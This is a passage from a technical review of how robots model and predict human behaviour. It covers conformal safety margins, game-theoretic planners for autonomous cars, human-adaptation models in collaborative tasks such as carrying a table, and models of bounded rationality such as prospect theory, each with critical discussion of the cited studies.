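A forecast can also be overconfident. For example, events it rates at 1% may happen 5% of the time. Conformal prediction corrects for this by basing a safety margin on how wrong past forecasts were. Suppose a designer has 99 recorded walks and notes the largest gap between forecast and actual position in each. For a 90% target, the safety margin is the 90th smallest of those gaps, say 0.6 metres. The next person then has at least a 90% chance of staying within 0.6 metres of the forecast.

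In general, with K past errors sorted from smallest to largest and an allowed miss rate m, the margin is the error at position (K + 1)(1 − m), with the position rounded up. The method works even with a poor forecast, but the margin will be wide. The new walk must be *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, which roughly means it comes from the same mix of situations and behaviour.

Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, use a related method that limits the average size of an error instead of how often errors occur. They start from

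h = d² − 1

where d is the distance in metres between robot and person, so h is negative when they are less than 1 metre apart. A rule called a control barrier function lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. Leaving out a small allowance for the time between decisions, the rule is

B = dh/dt + h ≥ 0

The rate dh/dt depends on what the person does next, so the robot can only predict B. It requires the predicted value to be at least λ, a margin for error. Calibration picks the smallest λ for which past errors in B exceed λ by no more than 0.01 on average, after a correction for limited data. Later time steps in the recordings are given more weight.

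The last step turns this average into a probability. If the average excess is at most 0.01, by Markov's inequality the excess is greater than 1 at most 1% of the time. With a total margin of λ + 1, a robot that is safe now will therefore be safe at the next time step with at least 99% probability. If both parties are standing still, the extra 1 alone raises the required distance from 1 metre to about 1.4 metres. The published steps for running the method on a robot mention only λ, so it is unclear whether the experiments included the extra margin.

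The theorem also includes a term for data that is not exchangeable. Gonzales and colleagues say this term is hard to calculate but likely to be small when conditions change gradually. The guarantee covers one time step of a tenth of a second, and their simulation of a head-on meeting has 80 steps. If each step had an independent 1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 55%.

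They simulated 100 head-on meetings with one person and 500 trips through a crowd:

| Planner | Collisions, one person | Reached goal, one person | Collisions, crowd | Reached goal, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for uncertainty | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Margin adjusted at each step | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

The adjusted margin, which a small neural network sets from the current situation, gave the best balance between avoiding collisions and reaching the goal. In the crowd, the robot had fewer collisions and reached its goal far more often than with the fixed margin. A planner that sampled possible futures but had no calibrated margin collided in 34.4% of crowd trips.

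However, Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot missed its 99% safety target because the network's estimates of the margin are imperfect. They also trained their crowd model on recordings of pedestrians with no robots present, so the results don't show how people would behave around a real robot.

### When the robot changes how people move

Conformal margins can also lose their guarantee when people react to the robot. Suppose engineers record pedestrians around a robot that drives boldly, calculate a margin from the prediction errors, and give the robot that margin. The robot then drives more cautiously, so people walk differently around it. Their new paths are no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones, so the guarantee no longer applies.

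Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who veers away from an approaching car, and gave the car a forecast that left this reaction out. They wanted 90% of walks to stay within a margin around the forecast, but when they calibrated the margin only once, almost none did. The pedestrian left the margin by moving away from the car, so these misses don't imply collisions, but the designer could no longer rely on the 90% figure to predict where the pedestrian would be.

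A margin calibrated once can be too wide or too narrow, as Binny and Dixit (2025) found in *Who Moved My Distribution?* using simulated vehicles that avoid each other. With two vehicles and an allowed miss rate of 15%, the margin missed only 0.3% of the time. It was far too wide, and some trips ended in deadlock. With three vehicles and an allowed rate of 10%, the same approach missed 40.4% of the time.

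The proposed remedy is to recalibrate under the robot's new behaviour and repeat this until the margin settles. After four rounds, with the forecasting network retrained in each, the three-vehicle miss rate fell to 7.1% and there were no collisions. Without retraining, the miss rate was 11.0%, and further rounds made the margins start changing again. The guarantee applies only once the process has settled, so until then the robot would be driving among people with a margin that might be wrong.

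Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead start with a very wide margin and narrow it safely. At each update they use

new margin = margin measured under the old plan + L × change in the plan

where L is the most that people's paths can shift for each unit of change in the robot's plan. In the car simulation, this kept at least 90% of walks within the margin, which settled at about 0.78 metres. For a simulated drone flying among five others, the margin shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre. That was an easier test. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions in a group that all behaved the same way, and even the uncorrected methods caused none.

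The designer has to set L, a limit on how strongly a person might react, which brings back part of the worst-case approach. Researchers can calculate L for a simulated pedestrian, but it is harder to set for real people, because a startled person may jump back or freeze after a very small change in what a car does. Neither group tested its method with people.

*When Environments Shift* (2026) lists interactions between road users, traffic density, visibility and social norms as reasons why conditions may differ from the recordings. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights past data to account for changes in an agent's own behaviour.

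### Forecasts that include the robot's plan

Learned forecasting now relies heavily on transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, and often predicts the movements of all the road users in a scene together. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) studies how these joint forecasts improve with more computing power, more data and larger models. It also notes that better forecasts may not lead directly to better driving. Some current software uses much cruder forecasts. Autoware, for example, predicts that road users will keep a steady speed.

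Forecasts that account for the robot's plan answer part of the frozen robot objection. Schmerling and colleagues feed each candidate plan into their network, so the planner can take into account that a human driver is likely to brake if the robot speeds up. In one example drive, the robot car edged towards the other lane because the network predicted that the human driver would yield. When the driver kept accelerating, the robot braked and let them pass.

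Trautman warns that this kind of forecast can make a robot too aggressive. If the forecast shows people giving way whatever the robot does, the robot's best plan is always to push ahead. Trautman's joint distribution doesn't give the robot this priority, and with it the robot stops predicting cooperation from someone who shows no sign of cooperating.

The recordings may also exaggerate how readily people yield. When one driver speeds up and the other brakes, it is often unclear who reacted to whom, because drivers also speed up when they see the other car slowing down. A network trained to predict one driver's actions from what the other does over the next 1.5 seconds can confuse the two cases. It may then overestimate how much room people will give a robot that accelerates first. Varying the robot's behaviour at random and recording what people do could test this. It would also show whether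 people treat a robot as they treat another driver, which recordings of human pairs cannot show.

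## The partner view: people respond and adapt to the robot

On the partner view, a person's next action depends on what the robot does, so the robot should choose its actions with that response in mind. For example, a driver usually brakes when a car starts to merge in front of them. Dragan uses this example to argue that robots should not treat people as "just obstacles that move". People are seldom the robot's opponents either. Most drivers, for instance, want to avoid a crash.

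A forecast learned from recordings can include some of these responses, but only the kinds that appear in the recordings. A partner model predicts the response from what the person wants, so it can also be used for manoeuvres that nobody has recorded. However, the designer has to assume how people make decisions, and that assumption may be wrong.

### Why the robot does not solve the whole game

In principle, the robot could write down both parties' rewards, calculate the best strategy for each and play its own part. Dragan objects, as with the roundabout merge, that this takes too much computation, that the game can have many equilibria and that people don't decide this way. The computation grows very quickly. If the person and the robot each choose among five actions ten times in a row, there are 25¹⁰ possible sequences of their combined actions, or about 95 trillion. There are far more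 strategies, because a strategy also covers how to react to whatever the other party does.

Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, add that a game usually has several equilibria even when both parties want the same thing. When a robot and a person meet in a corridor, for example, they can each keep to their right or each keep to their left. Neither gains by changing sides alone, so solving the game does not tell the robot which side to take. The robot also may not know the person's reward in advance.

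The simplest shortcut is to assume that the person shares the robot's goal and will follow the best joint plan. Dragan describes an online study in which 234 people worked with a robot avatar to visit a set of targets as quickly as possible. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot recalculated the joint plan after each target the person reached than when it kept its original plan. So even a crude model can be useful if the robot keeps correcting it. But the assumption of a shared goal doesn't suit traffic, where drivers have their own destinations.

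### The leader-follower game

In a leader-follower game, the robot commits to a plan and the person responds as though that plan were fixed. Dragan writes this as two nested problems:

u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

Here x is the current state, u_R and u_H are the robot's and the person's sequences of actions, and R_R and R_H are their total rewards over the planning period. The robot predicts the person's best response to each plan it considers, then chooses the plan that gives the robot the highest total reward. It carries out the first action of that plan, observes what the person has done and plans again. In the noisy-rational version, the robot assigns each possible response a probability proportional to exp(β × R_H) and compares plans by their average total reward to the robot.

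At the roundabout, the noisy-rational formula with β = 1 gave a 98% chance that the driver would brake if the robot pulled in. A forecast that left the robot out put the chance at 27%. Suppose the robot scores 10 for merging ahead of a driver who brakes, 4 for merging behind, and −100 for pulling in when the driver keeps going. If p is the probability of braking, merging ahead scores on average

10p − 100(1 − p)

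which is more than 4 once p is above about 94.5%. With p at 98%, the average is about 8, so the robot merges ahead. With p at 27%, it is about −70, so the robot merges behind.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) applied the leader-follower idea to driving in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. They learned the driver's reward by inverse reinforcement learning and treated the driver as choosing the best response to the robot car. A poster for the paper shows the same contrast as the example above. The car merges behind a driver it treats as a moving obstacle, but merges ahead of one it predicts will brake.

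The planner also found less obvious ways to change what drivers do. It had the car block two lanes to get a driver to move into a third. At an intersection where the planner scored higher if the other driver went first, the car backed up slightly, which made it safer for them to go. Sadigh and colleagues had not programmed any signals, though a human driver might read this as a polite one. The car reversed because the planner predicted that the other driver would then be more likely to go.

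According to Dragan, in tests with people in a driving simulator, the robot car earned a significantly higher reward with this planner than when it treated people as obstacles. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer. However, the reward is the robot's own score, so a higher one shows that the car could change people's driving to its advantage, but not that the drivers were better off. People may also yield differently on a real road, where a mistake could injure them.

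The model treats the human driver as a follower who knows the robot's plan and takes it as given. This leaves out drivers who try to influence the robot, for example by speeding up to discourage a merge. Real drivers also don't know the robot's plan and have to guess it from its movements so far.

Drivers may also learn to resist a robot's influence. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, people repeatedly met a simulated car that used a leader-follower planner, and chose whether to yield or pass. They passed it significantly more often in the last interaction than in the first. Growing skill at the driving task probably doesn't explain the change, because participants had already practised without autonomous cars until they reached expert-level scores. People who took part in person learned to anticipate the car and avoid it. The planner predicted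 each response without accounting for people's memory of earlier interactions.

### Habit, memory and willingness to adapt

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) models people as changing their behaviour during a task. In the paper, a person and a robot called HERB carry a table through a door. HERB should face the door so that its forward-facing sensor has a clear view of the way out. The person doesn't know this and may try to turn the table the other way. The table does not move while they disagree.

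The bounded-memory adaptation model describes the person with a habit, a memory and a willingness to adapt:

- The habit, which the researchers call a mode, is the person's current way of doing the task, such as turning the table anticlockwise.
- The person remembers only the last k steps, and takes whatever the robot did most often in them to be its way of doing the task.
- At each disagreement, the person switches to the robot's way with probability α, and otherwise keeps to their own.

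Ignoring a small allowance for random actions, the chance that someone is still holding out after n disagreements is

(1 − α)ⁿ

After three disagreements, 12.5% of people with α = 0.5 are still holding out, compared with 73% of people with α = 0.1. A robot that always insists will soon persuade the first group, but it could keep disagreeing with the second for a long time.

The robot estimates a new partner's α from what they do. Suppose it starts by treating five values of α as equally likely. Each time the person refuses to switch, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 100%.

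| Refusals so far | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Chance of switching next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 17% |
| 3 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 0% | 12% |

How long the robot should insist on the better position depends on how likely the person is to switch. In a later simulation of the same task, Nikolaidis and colleagues gave the robot 20 points for the better position and 15 for the worse one, and cut the value of future points by 10% per step. Giving way now is worth 15 points. If p is the chance that the person switches, insisting for one more step is worth 0.9 × (15 + 5p), which is more than 15 only if p is above a third. With the probabilities in the table, the robot should insist once and then give way. A bigger difference in points between the two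 positions would justify insisting for longer.

The number of past steps the robot remembers, k, also matters. In a pilot with 30 people and k set to 1, the person and the robot kept switching back and forth in 23% of cases. After a clash, both gave way at the same moment and clashed again. The person then returned to their original direction, which was also the direction the robot had just tried. Remembering only one step, the robot inferred that the person was following its lead, so it kept to that direction. With k = 3, it could tell that the person had simply gone back to their earlier choice.

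### Carrying a table with a robot

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model online with 69 people, who clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. They told participants that the table started slightly turned towards the worse position, to make that position seem the easier choice. They kept only the people who preferred it. Each person worked with one of three robots.

| Robot | What it did | Share of people who ended up doing it the robot's way |
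|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Always turned the table towards the better position | 100%, because there was no other way to finish |
| Adaptive | Started by insisting, then gave way to people who seemed unwilling to switch | 57% |
| Cross-trained | Swapped roles with the person to learn their preference | 26% |

The difference between 57% and 26% is statistically significant (p = 0.036). People also rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the fixed one, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and they were no more satisfied with it. Their trust in it was not meaningfully lower than in the cross-trained robot. So a robot can get more people to use a better method without the loss of trust that comes from never giving way. But the groups had only about 23 people each, and nobody had to hold up a real table while the robot stayed still.

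The researchers expected stubborn participants to adapt once they had seen the robot give way and trusted it more. In a follow-up with 43 people, trust rose among those who had refused to adapt, but only 13% of them switched when they repeated the task. Their own way of doing the task had worked, and they had also become more confident in it.

Another 58 people did the table task and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had refused to adapt in the table task, 79% refused again in the hallway, and some explained that they expected the robot to back down. One wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." The robot's model treats α as a fixed trait, but these people were adjusting their behaviour to what they had learned about the robot. People may therefore learn to hold out against a robot that is known to give way. Only half of those who had adapted in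 the table task did so again. Some of those who then refused said they were already on the correct side of the hallway, so social norms also affect α.

A robot may get more people to adapt if it also says what it wants them to do. In Nikolaidis and colleagues' study of verbal communication, with 151 people, 60% adapted to a robot that used actions alone. When the robot could also say "Let's rotate the table clockwise", everyone adapted, and trust stayed about the same. When it could instead say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% adapted, which was not significantly more than with actions alone, and several people doubted that it knew the best way. Dropping "I think" made no significant difference. The command may have worked partly because turning the table the other way had no downside for participants.

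### Learning what the robot can do

In the table-carrying model, a person either copies the robot's way of doing things or doesn't. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) considers people who learn only part of what they need to know. In its best-response model, the person chooses the best action given what they believe the robot can do. Each time the robot tries an action, there is a probability α that the person learns how that action works out, but they learn nothing about the robot's other actions. Here α measures how readily people learn, whereas in the table-carrying model it measured how willing they were to switch.

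The task was to clear a table over three rounds. People put cups in a blue bin, and the robot could pick up one bottle or two. The robot had two limits that people didn't know about. It could knock the blue bin off the table when it reached for the nearest bottle, and it could not lift the farthest bottle while it held water. The team scored a point for each object in the bins.

| Robot's action | Person only clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
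|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

People were likely to start by clearing only cups. If the robot tries to clear both bottles straight away, it fails and the team scores nothing in the first round. But with α = 0.9, the value the researchers used, the person probably knows what to do from then on. The expected total is 0 + 3.6 + 3.96, or about 7.6 points, compared with about 6.8 for picking up the nearest bottle every time and 6 for staying idle. The best plan is to fail on purpose in the first round. This doesn't mislead anyone, since the robot cannot lift a full bottle.

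A robot that expects people to learn everything at once picks up the nearest bottle first instead, for 1 point, and assumes the person will then also know to empty the far bottle. If people learn only about the action they have seen, the second round earns no points and the expected total is about 4.6.

In an experiment with 60 people and a real robot arm, teams scored 42% more with the partial-learning planner than with the other planner when the robot had to infer what people had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter asked people this after each round. The planner's overall effect was statistically significant (p < 0.001). People learned a little more slowly than the model assumed (73% knew the right response after one failure, not 90%), but by the third round everyone emptied the bottle. A few had emptied it before they saw any failure, because they had time.

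The researchers also proved a result that favours teaching early. If the robot can observe what people have learned, it should never go back to teaching once the person has learned the right response to one of its actions. It should keep using the best action the person understands. The computation needed for planning then grows only in proportion to the number of actions times the number of rounds. If the robot cannot observe what people have learned, the number of possible states triples with each extra action, reaching 59,049 for ten actions. In simulations of other tasks, the advantage of the partial-learning planner shrank over many rounds, since people eventually learned everything anyway.

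### Reasoning about each other's reasoning

Level-k models limit how far people think about what the other party is thinking. A level-0 person ignores the robot. A level-1 robot chooses the best response to a level-0 person, a level-2 person chooses the best response to that robot, and so on. Each level responds only to the one below, so neither the person nor the robot has to find an equilibrium.

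As an invented example, suppose a person and a robot push a heavy cart that needs about 10 units of force. Both want to minimise

(10 − h − r)² + h² + r²

where h and r are the person's and the robot's force. The best response to the other party is to supply half of what they leave over, so h = (10 − r)/2. A person who ignores the robot pushes with 5 units. The robot's best response to this is 2.5, and a person who expects 2.5 from the robot pushes with 3.75. After more rounds of reasoning, the person's force falls to 3.44, 3.36 and 3.34, and it approaches an equilibrium of 3.33. Someone who doesn't think about the robot at all therefore pushes 50% harder than the equilibrium predicts.

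In 2026, *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* introduced a method for estimating a person's level while they and a robot control something together. Before the interaction, a computer works out policies for five levels of human reasoning. During it, the robot compares how the system moved with how it would have moved under each policy, several times a second. It adds up the errors for each level and converts them into probabilities:

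P(level j) ∝ exp(−b × total error for level j)

The formula resembles the noisy-rational one, but b controls how strongly the robot reacts to prediction errors, not how rational the person is. The robot can also give older errors less weight, in case the person changes, although the tests did not use this option. The robot then picks the action with the lowest expected cost, taking all five probabilities into account.

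No human took part in the tests. The researchers simulated people by drawing from the same five policies the robot had stored, which makes estimation much easier than with a real person. On a standard control problem, the robot's probabilities came close to the true ones within 8 seconds. On a simulated two-jointed arm, they were still far from the true ones after a minute. In one case, the simulated person acted at level 3 about 83% of the time, but the robot estimated the probability at 36%. Levels may be hard to tell apart when they produce similar actions. In the cart example, the two highest levels differ by only about 0.02 units of force.

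On the standard problem, using all five probabilities cut the robot's cost by 40% compared with responding only to the likeliest level, and by 28% compared with averaging its stored responses to each level. But the robot saved effort partly by leaving more to the simulated person, whose effort rose by 4% and 8% respectively. For someone who needs physical help, this could be a poor trade. The method also assumes that the robot knows the person's goal and that the goal doesn't change. If a real person's behaviour matched none of the five policies, the robot would still divide its probabilities among them.

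### When the person has not seen the robot

All of these models can make a robot bolder, which is dangerous if the person isn't responding to it. In the merging example, suppose 10% of drivers have not noticed the robot and keep going whatever it does. The chance of braking falls from 98% to 88%, and the average score for merging ahead falls from about 8 to about −3. The merge is justified only if the robot is more than 96% sure the driver has seen it. Raising β doesn't solve this, because it makes only the attentive drivers more predictable.

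Supporters of the partner view reply that the robot can estimate how responsive someone is from their behaviour. Suppose the odds that a driver is attentive are 9 to 1, and the robot car first edges towards the lane. If 80% of attentive drivers ease off, and 10% of inattentive ones happen to slow down for another reason, then seeing the driver slow multiplies the odds by eight. They rise to 72 to 1, a probability of about 99%, and the robot can merge. If the driver doesn't slow, the odds fall to 2 to 1 and the robot should wait.

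Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for Cars that Coordinate with People*, had a robot car probe drivers like this to estimate their driving style or attention. The poster describes the car's objective at each step as

H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}) + λ × r_goal

where b_t is the car's belief about the driver at time t, H measures how uncertain that belief is, r_goal is the reward for getting on with the journey, and λ sets how much the journey counts. The car therefore earns points for actions that reveal something about the driver. One result was that it inched forward at an intersection to find out whether it could go. Probing worked significantly better than only watching.

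A robot can completely fail to learn what people want by watching them if it never does anything that calls for a response. In simulations for *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a car that only watched the driver behind it inferred that they wanted to travel at its own speed, when they may have been stuck behind it. A car that probed drivers by acting to get a response could identify those who wanted to go faster than 23 metres per second, about 51 miles per hour. It then slowed down in front of them so that they would change lanes.

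Robots can also probe more gently for whether a person will adapt. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe an assistive arm that someone steers with a joystick towards one of two bottles, while the robot rates the other bottle as the better choice. The arm first moves straight ahead, which commits it to neither. If the person adjusts the joystick to match, the robot guides them to the bottle it rates higher. If they keep pushing towards their own choice, it follows them. People whose robot adapted this way did better at the task than people whose robot only followed their preference, and they trusted their robot about as much.

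A wrong guess about someone's willingness to adapt does little harm when the choice is between two bottles. In traffic, testing that willingness brings the car closer to a driver who may not have seen it, and the estimate can go out of date within a second. For example, a driver may respond by slowing down and then look down at a phone. This is one reason to keep a safety monitor running underneath the planner.

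## People who err in predictable ways

The noisy-rational formula treats human error as random, but people's mistakes often follow a pattern. Many people prefer a sure gain to a gamble that pays more on average, and many underestimate how long a job will take. Individuals also repeat their own mistakes, such as walking the longer way to work every day. Random errors partly cancel out across people and over time, but errors in the same direction don't, so a robot that models them as random will keep making the same wrong prediction.

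In a choice between two options, the formula always gives the better one at least a 50% chance. If 75% of people choose the worse option, the closest the formula can get is 50%, with β = 0. With three or more options, the best one can fall below 50%, but as a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab points out, no value of β makes a worse option the most likely choice. More data doesn't help, because the problem is misspecification, a mismatch between the structure of a human model and how people behave.

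### Prospect theory

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, gave robots a human model from behavioural economics called cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. In this model, people misperceive both rewards and probabilities. A reward of R feels like

v(R) = Rᵃ for gains, and −λ(−R)ᵇ for losses

The exponents a and b lie between 0 and 1, so a difference between two large amounts feels smaller than the same difference between two small ones. If λ is above 1, losses count for more than equal gains. A probability of p feels like

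w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ also lies between 0 and 1 and can differ for gains and losses. With Tversky and Kahneman's usual value for gains, 0.61, a 5% chance feels like 13% and a 95% chance feels like 79%.

When an action has several possible gains, the model ranks them from best to worst. The weight of each is w(chance of doing at least this well) − w(chance of doing better). The model weights losses the same way, starting from the worst. The robot rescales the weights to add up to 1, multiplies each by the matching v(R), and adds up the results. This perceived value replaces the average reward in the noisy-rational formula. The person still chooses with some noise, but the worse option can now be the one they are most likely to choose. Setting a, b, λ and γ all to 1 recovers the ordinary noisy-rational model.

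### A yellow light

In Kwon and colleagues' first study, 30 people answered online questions about a scenario in which they were returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. They could speed up and risk a $500 ticket, or stop and pay a fee for returning the car late. A driverless car waiting to turn across their path would need to predict which they would do. The researchers varied the chance of the light turning red (5% or 95%), the time to decide (8 seconds or unlimited), and what they told people about the odds (a percentage, the record of 380 earlier cars, or nothing).

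Most people stopped in every condition. Stopping was the better choice when the light usually turned red, but speeding up was better when it turned red only 5% of the time, because the expected fine was then only $25. In other questions where one option was much better, people chose it 93% of the time, so the bias mattered mainly when the options were close.

The researchers scored each model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between real and predicted choices:

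KL = Σ p × ln(p/q)

Here p is the share of people who chose an action and q is the share the model predicted. The reported score is the logarithm of this number, so lower is better. The risk-aware model averaged −5.7 and the noisy-rational model −3.3. If people are split almost evenly, those scores correspond to missing the true share by about 4 and 14 percentage points, respectively. The risk-aware model's advantage came from the 5% condition, and at 95% the two models did about equally well.

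In the fitted model, people were cautious because they overestimated both the chance of a red light and the cost of running it. But a driver might also stop because they fear a crash or dislike breaking the law. The fines don't reflect either reason, so some of the apparent misjudgement could be an ordinary preference.

### A tower of cups

In the second task, a person and a robot arm stack five cups. A stable tower always stands and earns 20 points. An unstable one takes less effort and earns 105 points if it stands, but it falls 80% of the time and then earns nothing. The unstable tower averages 21 points, so a robot that assumes people are noisily rational predicts that they will build it.

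Fifty people watched five videos of each kind of tower online and then chose one. Most preferred the stable tower, and the Stanford AI Lab gives the share in preliminary studies as 84%. The noisy-rational model's prediction error, on a log scale where lower is better, was −1.3, about the same as predicting an even split when the true share is 84%. The risk-aware model's was −8.7.

Ten people then worked with a real robot arm in the laboratory. After ten practice rounds, each built one tower with a robot that used the noisy-rational model and one with a robot that used the risk-aware model. The participants chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisy-rational robot often reached for the cup the person wanted and had to change its plan. Teams finished significantly faster with the risk-aware robot, and people felt more efficient with it.

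The risk-aware arm also moved a shorter distance, which the researchers treated as a sign of safety because clashes led to longer paths. They report the difference as significant at the 5% level, but their test statistic (t = 2.24 with ten people) gives p ≈ 0.052 on a two-sided test, slightly above the threshold.

The accuracy results also need careful interpretation. Kwon and colleagues report overall p-values below 0.001, but these tests appear to compare 30 sets of fitted parameters rather than individual people. If so, the tests provide little evidence about whether other people would choose the same way. Kwon and colleagues also scored the models on the same choices they used to fit them, which favours the more flexible model. The risk-aware model has six adjustable parameters. Three of them matter when there are no losses, which is more than enough to match a single percentage. The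 noisy-rational model's failure is stronger evidence, because no value of β could have matched the choices.

### Do people misjudge the odds?

People could prefer the stable tower without misjudging any probabilities. The towers are worth 21 and 20 points on average, so a small change in how people value points is enough to reverse the order. Suppose people judge the 20% chance correctly, but value a score at pointsᵃ. They prefer the stable tower if

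20ᵃ > 0.2 × 105ᵃ

which holds for any a below about 0.97. With a = 0.9, the stable tower is worth 14.8 and the unstable one 13.2. A noisy-rational robot that measured reward this way would also predict the stable tower.

In this task, distorted probabilities push people towards the unstable tower. With Tversky and Kahneman's usual parameters (a = 0.88 and γ = 0.61), the 20% chance feels like 26%, and the unstable tower has a value of about 15.7, compared with 14.0 for the stable one. A robot using these parameters would have wrongly predicted that people would choose the unstable tower. Kwon and colleagues' model predicted the stable tower because they fitted its parameters to people's choices.

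A maze study in their appendix gives better evidence for distorted probabilities. Seventeen people each played two games, and each game had a 5% chance of using a second set of rewards. The researchers fitted the models to each person's moves in one game and tested them on the other, so extra parameters did not automatically give a model an advantage. The risk-aware model still did significantly better.

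In the test game, 12 of the 17 chose a 5% chance of 25 points over a certain 2 points, although the gamble is worth only 1.25 points on average. If people didn't distort probabilities, they would make that choice only if a were above about 1.19, and then they would also prefer the unstable tower. With the usual parameters of prospect theory, the gamble feels worth about 2.2 and the certain reward about 1.8, so the theory predicts that people will gamble. In another choice, 15 of the 17 accepted a slightly lower average to avoid a 5% risk of losing 10 points.

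These samples are all small, and the driving and cup studies involve single decisions. Kwon and colleagues also point out that the robot must know the rewards and probabilities the person faces, and that the extra parameters can cause overfitting when data are scarce.

### People who repeat themselves

Errors can also be consistent over time. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the robot already knows the person's reward, the noisy-rational model treats each day's choice as independent, so it still predicts route B on the fifth day.

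Laidlaw and Dragan apply the same exponential formula to whole policies:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

The robot updates these probabilities as it watches the person. To simplify, suppose there are only two routes, B is worth 1 unit more per day, β = 1, and the person follows one of three policies. The table weights each policy by its average daily reward.

| Policy | Before the first day | After four days of route A |
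|---|---|---|
| Always takes A | 19% | 91% |
| Always takes B | 51% | 0% |
| Picks at random each day | 31% | 9% |
| **Chance of route A the next day** | **34%** | **95%** |

The noisy-rational model would put the chance of route A at 27% on the first day and still at 27% on the fifth.

A real task has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns a string of random numbers into a policy, and rewarded it for producing policies that were successful and varied. They sampled 50,000 policies and trained a second network to predict a policy's next action from its earlier actions. This method doesn't need recordings of people, but it does require knowing what people are trying to achieve.

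The test used recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the noisy-rational model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The new method did nearly as well as a network trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchen, although it had less than three minutes to learn about each player.

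Most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing. When the researchers excluded these, the noisy-rational model improved but still did worse than the new method, which was slightly less accurate than the network trained on recordings. They also used the method to train robot partners, but tested them only with a simulated player.

### Running out of time to think

Some mistakes come from stopping a search too early. Suppose a maze has an exit worth 3 points two steps away and one worth 10 points eight steps away. Someone who looks only five steps ahead will take the nearer exit. A robot that models people as noisily rational can fit this choice only by lowering β, and it will then predict that the same person will choose badly even when both exits are within five steps.

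Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, instead model the person as running a sensible search that stops after a limited number of steps. They call that number the person's inference budget. The robot doesn't know the budget, so it averages over the possibilities:

P(action) = Σ P(budget) × P(action | goal, budget)

It estimates the goal and the spread of budgets together from behaviour. This is practical for any search that improves its answer step by step, because a 20-step search also produces the answer for every shorter budget.

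The researchers tested how often the model predicted the right answer in three tasks:

| Task | Inference budgets | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Next move in a maze (simulated) | 44% | 20% |
| Colour a speaker was describing, players grouped by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colour a speaker was describing, rounds grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Next move in chess, players grouped by rating | 44.17% | 43.77% |

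The large gain in the maze is unsurprising, since Jacob and colleagues generated the moves with their own model. The gains were tiny or absent in the colour and chess data, which came from people. The first three rows show gains over a noisy-rational model. The chess row uses a stronger comparison model, which kept the length of the search fixed and varied how much players relied on their first impression of a move.

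The estimated budgets may be more useful than the predictions. In chess, they were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time per move. In the colour game, the budget counted rounds of level-k-style reasoning about what the listener would understand, and better players had larger budgets. A robot that knew someone's goal and budget could point out an option they were unlikely to find, though Jacob and colleagues did not test this.

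### Forgetting what you saw

A person can also reason well and still err because of a faulty memory. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) gives the example of someone who looks for their phone in several unlikely places because they have forgotten where they last used it. Each step of the search makes sense given what they remember. The table-carrying model in the previous section limited memory to the last few steps, whereas in this model memories fade at random.

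In the test, a simulated person looks at an object in a room at the bottom of a T-shaped maze, walks up a corridor and turns towards the matching object. At every step, each stored sighting of the object has a probability φ of disappearing. With φ = 0.4, a single sighting has an 8% chance of surviving five steps. With four sightings, the chance that at least one survives rises to 28%.

The researchers trained simulated people to do as well as they could at different values of φ, where a higher value means worse memory. With perfect memory, they looked once and went to the right place. At φ = 0.4 they looked for longer, and at φ = 0.7 they sometimes turned back to check again. With no memory, they skipped the room and guessed. A noisy-rational model would treat the turning back as a random error.

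To estimate φ, the robot tries several possible values and simulates many possible memories for each. It gives more weight to the values and memories that would have led to the action it just saw. After 100 steps, the average error in its estimate of φ was below 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1.

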